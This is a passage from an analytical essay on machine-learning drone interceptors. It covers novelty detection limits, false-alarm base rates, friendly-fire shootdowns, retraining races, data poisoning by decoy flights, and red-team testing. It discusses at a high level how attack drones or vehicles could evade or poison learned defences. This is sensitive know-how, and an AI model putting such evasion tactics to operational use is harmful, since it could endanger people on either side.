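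An interception lasts seconds, and the guarantee is very weak over such a short time. If the allowed share of misses starts at 10%, the first 23 predictions can all miss before that share falls below zero and the method makes the next margin infinite. An infinite margin is certain to contain the drone, but the interceptor can't use it to decide where to steer.

The long-run average can also hide a complete failure. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions in each engagement, and nine drones in a row fly so predictably that every prediction is a hit. The allowed share of misses climbs from 10% to 55%, and the margins shrink. If the tenth drone then dodges so well that all 100 predictions miss, the allowed share returns to 10%, and the overall share of misses is also 10%, exactly on target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the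 usual one because it covers only the average over the stream of data. A sudden widening of the margins is still a useful warning that recent predictions have been poor.

### When novelty cannot be learned

Better algorithms can't remove every blind spot. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a detector can learn to recognise new data from familiar examples alone. They call a problem learnable if, for every kind of new data under consideration, the same algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its type of model can achieve, given enough familiar examples.

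They proved that this is impossible if those kinds include new data that overlap with the familiar data. For example, suppose a fifth of familiar aircraft fly low. If a new attack drone always flies low, the best detector may flag low tracks. If it always flies high, flagging low tracks only produces false alarms. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns from them alone has no basis for choosing the right rule.

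Some of Fang and colleagues' impossibility results hold even when the familiar and new data don't overlap. Their other theorems show that detection is learnable for images when the new ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their results rule out a guarantee across all possible threats, but a particular detector may still work well against a particular drone.

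An opponent can create the overlap on purpose. An attack drone that flies exactly like its predecessors will not set off a novelty alarm, but interceptors have trained on that behaviour, so a novelty detector can help the defence even if it never goes off. The attacker gains more by imitating something that the defence does not shoot at, such as a light aircraft or one of the defender's own drones. The drone can also fly like its predecessors until the last seconds, when detection methods that need a batch of data are too slow.

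Looking harmless may help an attacking drone get past defenders. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reports that the defenders of Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, may have mistaken the drone that struck it in January 2024 for a returning American one. The account was preliminary, and the same mistake could have happened whether the resemblance was deliberate or coincidental.

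A novelty detector also cannot flag a drone as unusual if no sensor has picked it up. A US Army investigation found that an Iranian drone that killed six soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 had evaded the defence systems, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). The drone, a jet-powered Shahed, dived vertically onto its target. A person familiar with the findings said that no sensor had picked it up, as Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) reports.

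### What 585 alarms contain

New threats are rare at first, so even a good detector's alarms are unreliable. Suppose radars record 10,000 tracks, of which 100 belong to a new kind of attack drone. The other 9,900 are harmless objects of familiar kinds. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the new drones. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 495 harmless objects. Only about 15% of the 585 alarms are correct.

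The table compares this detector with a more selective one and with two whose error rates come from the studies above. Those rates were measured on road traffic and land photographs, so they only illustrate what such rates would mean for an interceptor.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
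| A more selective detector | 90% | 1% | 189 | 48% |
| Guo and Su, highway traffic | 95% | 24% | 2,471 | 4% |
| Almansour and Tonguz, lowest false alarm rate | 95% | 83% | 8,312 | 1% |

Picking tracks at random would also be right 1% of the time.

At the low prices of Ukrainian interceptors, sending one after each of the 495 harmless objects would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1 million. A defence with enough crews might accept that to stop 90 attack drones, but it could not put people at risk if some of the harmless objects were airliners or helicopters.

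### Aircraft that defenders mistook for threats

Air defences made such mistakes long before anyone built learned interceptors. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, during a fight with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. An operator also wrongly linked the airliner to a military transponder code. The decisive errors were human, but the ship's large screens made them easier to make because they did not show altitude.

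In two engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile systems misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles, and people who could have stopped the launches trusted the software. In March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria for flight behaviour that a British board of inquiry considered far too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. In April, another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had tracked as a ballistic missile.

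In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its direction system, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator then fired without permission. On this account, the crew's setup error produced the wrong data, and no classifier was to blame. A Canadian government team considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

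In February 2026, a US military crew hunting drones used a laser to shoot down one near Fort Hancock, Texas, that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency. The government called the drone "seemingly threatening" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, 2026). The agency had not told the Pentagon that it would be flying there (CBS News, *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*), which was a human failure of coordination. But officials did not explain what prompted the shot (Slayton, *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*, 2026), so software may or may not have contributed. Earlier that month, another laser target in the area that officials had described as a cartel drone was reportedly a party balloon (FOX 7 Austin, *US military accidentally shoots down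 own drone at Texas border, lawmakers say*).

In a Ukrainian case from January 2026, an interceptor drone crew destroyed a Switchblade 600, an American-made attack drone launched by their own side, after mistaking it for a Russian V2U. According to Beskrestnov, Ukrainian jamming had cut the Switchblade's control link, and it had returned to a backup point and was circling near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system then showed it as hostile. Beskrestnov adds that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target while commanders demand quick results. Forsal's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował* blames the operator for attacking without verification. The loss may have required both the mistaken hostile mark and the operator's failure to verify the target, and it is unclear whether a person or software added the mark.

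The Switchblade was a friendly drone behaving unusually, which a novelty detector would flag. A defence that treats "unfamiliar" as "hostile" would mistake friendly drones for enemy ones more often. In some situations, troops accept that risk. A representative of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, told Business Insider that it is better to shoot down anything resembling a drone that flies at you from less than 100 metres away.

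The same rule would be disastrous for crewed aircraft. On 1 October 2026 a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026). УНН's *російський винищувач Су-35 дружнім вогнем збив свій вертоліт* (2026) reports that the helicopter was mistaken for a drone and that three of its crew died. Both outlets are Ukrainian, and neither establishes whether the pilot or the fighter's systems made the error.

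Drone attacks can also lead to mistakes by weapons that were not built to stop drones. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets during Iranian drone and missile attacks, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 after a series of drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. The US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting", with no cause given, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The aircrews survived both incidents. None of the 2026 accounts attributes a shootdown to a trained model.

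### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on what is in doubt. If the system can't tell what an object is, the crew should usually hold fire and find out. If the crew already knows that the target is hostile and only its movement is unusual, breaking off the engagement would help the attacker, so the crew should decide how best to continue.

A human decision works best when it is made early. A Shahed flying at 185 km/h takes about 16 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, which leaves time to call another unit or check flight plans. In the last four seconds before a head-on collision, a person can do little more than abort. The number of alarms also matters, because one person would need almost ten hours to spend a minute on each of the 585. People who look at the same picture as the software may also make the same mistake, as van Hamersveld and colleagues' operators did when the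 detector chose a wrong target.

A second sensor provides evidence that the first did not have. Suppose it also has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, its errors are independent of the first detector's, and the crew acts only when both agree. Alarms fall from 585 to about 106, of which 81 are correct, but missed drones rise from 10 to 19. A live record of friendly drones' positions, such as the one in Ukraine's Delta system, can serve as a further check. But such records fail when an operator doesn't report a flight, as in Texas, and transponders can break, as the Tornado's probably did.

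Switching to a simpler guidance rule needs no extra time or equipment, but it helps only if the problem lies in the learned policy. It won't correct a detector that has locked on to the wrong object. The effect also depends on the setting. In Gavin and colleagues' experiment, switching from the learned pursuer to adapted proportional navigation against the evader with the repulsion rule would have helped in the large arena and hurt in the small one.

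False alarms make switching away from the learned policy less attractive, because that policy is often better against familiar targets. Suppose that in the large arena, correct alarms come from hovering drones and false alarms come from evaders like the one used in training. Switching then helps only if more than about 18% of alarms are correct, and in the 585-alarm example only 15% are. Recordings of the flights that triggered the alarms are worth keeping whichever response the crew chooses, because engineers will need them to retrain the model.

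## Can defenders retrain and test faster than attackers adapt?

Around the end of May 2026, photographs appeared online of Russian army trucks with white stripes or swirls painted all over them, even on the wheels and tyres. Ukraine had begun using drones with machine vision, including the American-made Hornet, to hunt supply trucks far behind the front. Newdick (2026) concluded in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that Russia was probably trying to confuse the drones' recognition software.

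Todd Humphreys, an aerospace specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution" because they no longer look like the classifier's training images. He expected any one paint job to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern, so Ukraine would have to retrain it again. A Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics.

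A classifier that ignored paint would avoid this cycle, but a weapon using it might attack the wrong vehicles. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, gave the example of a model trained to recognize military buses, which should not put school buses in the same category.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the paint helps. Newdick points out that it makes the trucks easier for people to see, that it may not affect infrared cameras, and that engineers could teach drones to look for the pattern. In November Russia also placed uniformed mannequins along roads, probably to distract drones with machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) reports that there are no reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

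Even good records may not settle such a question. In the First World War, Britain painted ships in similar "dazzle" patterns so that submarine crews would misjudge their course and distance. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) cites a British analysis from 1918, in which submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12%. But of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones. There is no comparable record for the Russian trucks.

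The stripes change how a truck looks but not how it drives, so they are only partly comparable to a change in how an attack drone flies. Ukrainian engineers could collect training images by painting a truck the same way and photographing it from every side. To retrain a tracker or a policy for new flight behaviour, they need recordings of that behaviour or a simulation good enough to replace them.

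### A simple model of the race

Suppose an interceptor catches 80% of the targets it goes after. Each time the opponent changes how its drones fly, the catch rate falls to 40% and stays there until engineers install a retrained model. If retraining takes R days and changes come every T days, then as long as R is no longer than T,

average catch rate = 80 − 40 × R / T

If retraining takes 10 days and changes come every 40 days, the interceptor spends 10 days at 40% and 30 days at 80%, for an average of 70%. If changes come every 10 days, it stays at 40%, because each update arrives just as the opponent changes again. These figures are invented, and so are the others in this table, which only illustrates how the two speeds interact:

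| Days between changes | Retraining takes 5 days | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 78% | 76% | 67% |
| 40 | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| 20 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 14 | 66% | 51% | 40% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Shortening retraining by a day helps more when attackers adapt more often. It adds 1 percentage point to the average if they change every 40 days and almost 3 points if they change every 14 days.

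Real changes would not come on a fixed schedule. If they come at random times, still T days apart on average, the model is up to date whenever there has been no change in the last R days. The probability of that is e^(−R/T), where e is about 2.718. With R and T both at 10 days, the model is up to date 37% of the time, and the average catch rate is about 55% instead of the 40% under a fixed schedule, because some gaps are long enough for the defenders to catch up.

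A mixed fleet also reduces the loss. If half the interceptors use a system that the change does not affect, the overall rate drops to 60% instead of 40%, and the average stays at or above 60% even if the opponent changes every 10 days. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says in *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026) that more than 150 Ukrainian companies make interceptors, and that a country defending itself against Shaheds needs at least ten types. His reasons were competition and the need for different types to do different jobs. A mixed fleet would help less against changes in flight if its types shared the same trained network or training videos.

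The model's most doubtful assumption is that the opponent always has another change ready that halves the catch rate. The opponent may eventually run out of easy changes and have to reuse old behaviour. If the retrained interceptor still handles that behaviour, the catch rate doesn't fall.

### How fast the two sides adapt in Ukraine

Estimates of the real cycle range from weeks to months. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, David Axe reports that the drone analyst Samuel Bendett put the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months in the summer of 2025. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put it at a few months, sometimes a few weeks. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army with 38 interviews, describes innovation cycles measured in weeks.

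If retraining takes 10 days, the model above gives averages of 51% and 76% for the two ends of Bendett's range. But his range covers drones and defences of every kind, and many of the changes Molloy describes are to radio links and other hardware. No Ukrainian source has published how long it takes to retrain an interceptor's network and get it to the crews. SkyFall's crews can load a new network in the field, so installation is probably not the slowest step, at least for that company.

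One crew's account suggests that attackers can respond within a couple of months. In *How Ukraine’s air defence warriors take aim at Putin’s drone swarms*, a soldier with the call sign Odesit says that his unit shot down 60 to 70 Shaheds in a month and a half, using semi-autonomous interceptors that home in on heat. Then the Shaheds began to dodge just before impact. Odesit believes that the Russians tried this on his unit first because it had shot down so many. But this is one soldier's interpretation, and the Russians may have been working on the dodge for much longer.

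Some defensive changes do not involve retraining. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones, so Ukraine fitted many more drones with thermal cameras. Axe cites figures from the Institute for the Study of War showing that Russia's daily gains peaked at about 27 square miles at the start of December and fell to about 4 by the end of the month. He credits the thermal cameras for the decline, although other things probably contributed.

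New aircraft take longer to field. At the start of October 2026, manufacturers expected it could take up to six months to train pilots and build enough interceptors to counter the jet-powered drones, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). Russia had moved faster, increasing its launches of jet-powered drones about fourfold from June to July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, which says that Ukraine's leaders had not anticipated them.

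The defence as a whole recovered sooner than that six-month estimate. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, calculates that 255 jets got through in the last week of November, and that roughly twice as many would have at the summer's interception rates. But fighter aircraft contributed to this recovery, so it does not measure retraining. The new interceptor drones had shot down dozens of jets while still in testing, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*.

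### Sharing recordings

A single company sees only a small part of the war, so pooling recordings can shorten the wait for examples. One of Ukraine's two main schemes is Brave1 Dataroom, built with the US software company Palantir. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026, according to the defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Soldiers collect the material, and the ministry said at the launch that it would gradually expand the collection.

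The second scheme, Avengers Labs, covers ground and air targets. It holds more than 5 million labelled frames, mostly from drones that feed Ukraine's Delta battle-management system. More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on it, and three products made with it are used in combat, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

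In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country whose companies could apply to use the platform. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that up to twelve companies will train models inside a secure system without being able to download the pictures. This restriction makes a leak harder, which matters because an opponent with the recordings could work out which behaviours are missing from them.

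The Ukrainian ministry regularly adds new recordings, but it releases them after an unspecified delay to avoid endangering soldiers. In the invented example with changes every 40 days, 10 extra days would lower the average catch rate from 70% to 60%. A delay that does little harm when training a model to recognize tanks, which look much the same from month to month, could matter a lot when training one on a new flight pattern.

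### Too few examples, and late labels

Defenders collect data on a new behaviour most slowly when few drones use it. Russia launched about 273 long-range drones a day in the last week of November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. If 2% of them used a new manoeuvre and interceptors filmed a third of those, defenders would get fewer than two recordings a day and need about 110 days to collect 200. If the share rose to 60%, collecting 200 would take less than four days, but by then many drones would already be getting through.

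Counting frames overstates the supply of training data, because 3,000 images may come from less than two minutes of video showing only a handful of drones. A whole encounter with a manoeuvring drone may provide only one useful example for training a policy or a motion predictor.

Each recording also needs a label, and some labels come late or are wrong. A crew may not know whether a drone dodged, drifted in the wind or followed its planned route. Engineers may have to wait for wreckage to find out whether it was armed. The Switchblade that a Ukrainian crew shot down in January was wrongly labeled "hostile".

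Software can speed up labelling, but its mistakes can enter the new training set. A system trained on the Avengers Labs platform finds 70% of enemy targets in drone video in real time, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. If engineers relied on such a system alone to label new footage, they would mark the other 30% as background and train the next model to ignore them. People therefore need to check at least a sample of what the software leaves unmarked.

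### Forgetting old threats

Training a network on new examples can make it forget some of what it learned from old ones. This happened mildly when Dadboud and colleagues adapted their detector to drones in front of trees. In a war, an opponent could easily exploit this forgetting by going back to what it did before the update.

Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings with the new ones, much as population training does with stored opponents. But when the new behaviour is rare, there may be too few recordings of it to balance the old ones. If a company adds 100 new recordings to 10,000 old ones, the new ones make up only about 1% of the training material. Showing each new recording 25 times as often as each old one raises their share to 20%, but the network may then memorise those 100 recordings instead of learning the manoeuvre.

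### The bias in interception videos

The 10,000 interception videos that SkyFall and other companies use probably include few drones that escaped, so they may underrepresent drones that dodge. Suppose interceptors pursue 1,000 drones, of which 900 fly straight and 100 dodge, and catch 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. If engineers keep only the videos of those 810 and 20 successful interceptions, dodging drones make up 2.4% of the collection, although they made up 10% of the targets.

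The 20 dodges in the collection are also the ones that failed. They may have been slower or later than the 80 that worked, so a model trained on them could underestimate how sharply the drone can turn.

If engineers know the catch rates, they can correct the proportions by weighting each video by 1 divided by the probability that it entered the collection. Each dodging drone then counts 5 times and each straight-flying one 1.11 times, which restores the original 100 dodging and 900 straight-flying drones. Weighting does not recover the missing videos of dodges, and if a manoeuvre always works, the collection contains no example of it to weight.

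The better remedy is to save data from failed interceptions. An interceptor that misses usually sends video until it loses the target, and ground radar may follow the drone for longer. Engineers then have to record how each encounter ended. Without such records, labelling all sixteen supposed evasions in the Russian film as escapes might mean mislabelling some hits.

### Planted data

An opponent can also deliberately corrupt the training data, which computer scientists call poisoning. It could break into a database and change labels, though the restrictions on access to Avengers Labs offer some protection against that. Russia could also poison the data without touching the database, because it controls how its drones fly while Ukraine films them. If it flew cheap decoys oddly for a few weeks, engineers could end up devoting an update to a manoeuvre that the armed drones never use.

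The same could happen with the striped trucks. If Ukraine trained its drones to hunt for stripes, Russia could paint stripes on worthless vehicles and leave the valuable ones green. Newdick cites a related warning from Schuyler Moore, formerly the chief technology officer of US Central Command, that programmers could spend a great deal of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

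There is no public evidence that Russia has poisoned an interceptor's training data. Engineers can guard against poisoning by recording where each example came from, comparing video with radar tracks and wreckage, and checking whether a small batch of new data has an unusually large effect on the model. These checks take time and may delay the response to a real change in how attack drones fly.

### What happened to malware detectors

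Malware researchers have measured a similar race with far more data than anyone has on drones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) examined Android malware detectors using about 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016, roughly a tenth of them malicious. A detector gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. Earlier studies had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 out of 1.

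Pendlebury and colleagues showed that many such scores were too good because of how researchers had chosen the test data. Often they had shuffled apps from different years, so the detector trained on some malware that was newer than the malware in its test. *TESSERACT* sets three rules to prevent this:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The harmless and malicious apps in each test must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can tell them apart by their age.
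- The test must contain a realistic share of malware.

When they trained the detectors on one year of apps and tested them on each month of the next two years, the scores dropped well below the published ones. They summarise the decline in one number, the area under time. If the detector scores s₁ in the first test period, s₂ in the second and so on up to s_N, then

area under time = [½(s₁ + s₂) + ½(s₂ + s₃) + … + ½(s_N₋₁ + s_N)] / (N − 1)

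Suppose one detector scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 in three successive periods and another scores 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The first scores higher at release, but its area under time is 0.70 and the second's is 0.75. A buyer who can only rarely update its interceptors should prefer the second kind.

Later work found the same decline and some ways to slow it. Chen, Ding and Wagner, in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), trained a detector on one year of apps and saw its F1 fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then retrained it repeatedly, with analysts labeling only the new apps that the software ranked as most informative. Their method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier one, and raised fewer false alarms. Standard detectors still lose accuracy over time when tested on *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million apps from 12 years.

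Choosing which examples experts label could also help interceptor developers, because expert time is scarce. But malware analysts can collect many new samples, keep exact copies and rerun them as often as they like, whereas an attack drone that escapes an interceptor may leave only a few seconds of blurred video. On the other hand, physics limits how a drone can move, so there are fewer ways to fly a heavy aircraft to a target than to rewrite a program.

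### How to test an updated model

Engineers can apply the first rule of *TESSERACT* directly by training the new model on engagements up to a certain date and testing it on later ones. They can then move the date forward and repeat. They should keep all the frames of one engagement on the same side of the date. If they shuffle frames instead, the test will contain near-copies of training frames and the score will be too high.

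A time-ordered test estimates how well the model copes with the changes that happened during the test period. Those changes may all be small, so engineers can create a harder test by holding out a whole type of drone. For example, they could train a detector without any pictures of the Geran-5 and then measure how many Geran-5s it finds. Repeating this for each type shows which unfamiliar drone the detector misses most often, and that worst result is a more useful warning than the average. Engineers can hold out manoeuvres in the same way, but they first have to divide them into sensible groups.

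Neither test includes an opponent who reacts to the new model. For that, engineers need a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the defence. The defended Go programs lost many games once their attackers had trained again, so in a fair test the engineers freeze the updated interceptor first and then give the red team time to look for a weakness. If the engineers fix that weakness, the red team attacks again, and the score that counts is the one from the attack after the final fix.

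Most of this can happen in simulation, but some of it should happen in the air, for example against replica Shaheds like SkyFall's. A replica would be a harder test if its pilot could try anything a loaded Shahed can do, instead of flying a fixed course. The red team needs freedom to try new manoeuvres, or it will miss the next one that attackers use. But its drone should stay within the physical limits of a real attack drone, because testing with a more agile one will reveal weaknesses that no attacker can use.

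Flight tests can produce only limited evidence, because each one takes time and may destroy an aircraft. An interceptor with a true failure rate of 10% would still have about a 4% chance of catching its target in all of 30 red-team flights. This calculation also covers only the tactics that the red team tried.

Every update also needs a regression test, which checks that the new model still handles old threats and rejects harmless objects. Developers keep a fixed collection of such cases and refuse any update that does clearly worse on one of them. They must not train on this collection, and they need to refresh it now and then because choosing the versions that pass gradually tunes their models to it.

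Testing delays an update, and the opponent can exploit the delay. In the invented example with changes every 40 days, 4 days of testing lower the average catch rate from 70% to 66%. Testing is still worthwhile if more than about 13% of updates would otherwise be faulty, assuming that a faulty update leaves the rate at 40% until the next change and that testing prevents this. If changes come every 14 days, the same 4 days use up all the remaining time, so skipping the tests gives a higher catch rate. Skipping them could still be the wrong decision, because the catch rate does not count friendly aircraft that a faulty update mistakes for targets. Automated overnight tests shorten the delay, and crews can also try an update on a few interceptors before everyone installs it.

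### What US guidance asks for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version already requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. Testing only against recordings of last year's drones would not meet that requirement.

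The directive also requires further testing when developers change a system after its first operational tests, including regression tests of critical safety features. Some weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, but they must still be tested. The directive doesn't specify how many attempts the adversary in a test should get or how much it should know. It binds only the US military, so it does not apply to Ukraine's own interceptors.

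*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, it describes three kinds of attack. Evasion attacks manipulate the inputs to a trained model, poisoning attacks interfere with training, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data.

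In the taxonomy, a drone that flies differently to escape an interceptor is closest to evasion, and decoys that spoil the next round of training are closest to poisoning. The fit is imperfect because much of the evasion research it covers concerns small changes to digital inputs such as pictures. The taxonomy also lists attacks and defences without estimating how likely any of them is in an air war.

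Its categories are most useful for specifying what a red team may do. One test could give the team only what Russia learns from ordinary attacks, roughly which drones got through. Another could give it a complete interceptor, as if Russia had captured one with its software intact. If a system did well in the first test and badly in the second, its users would know how urgently they needed a new model after losing an interceptor behind enemy lines.
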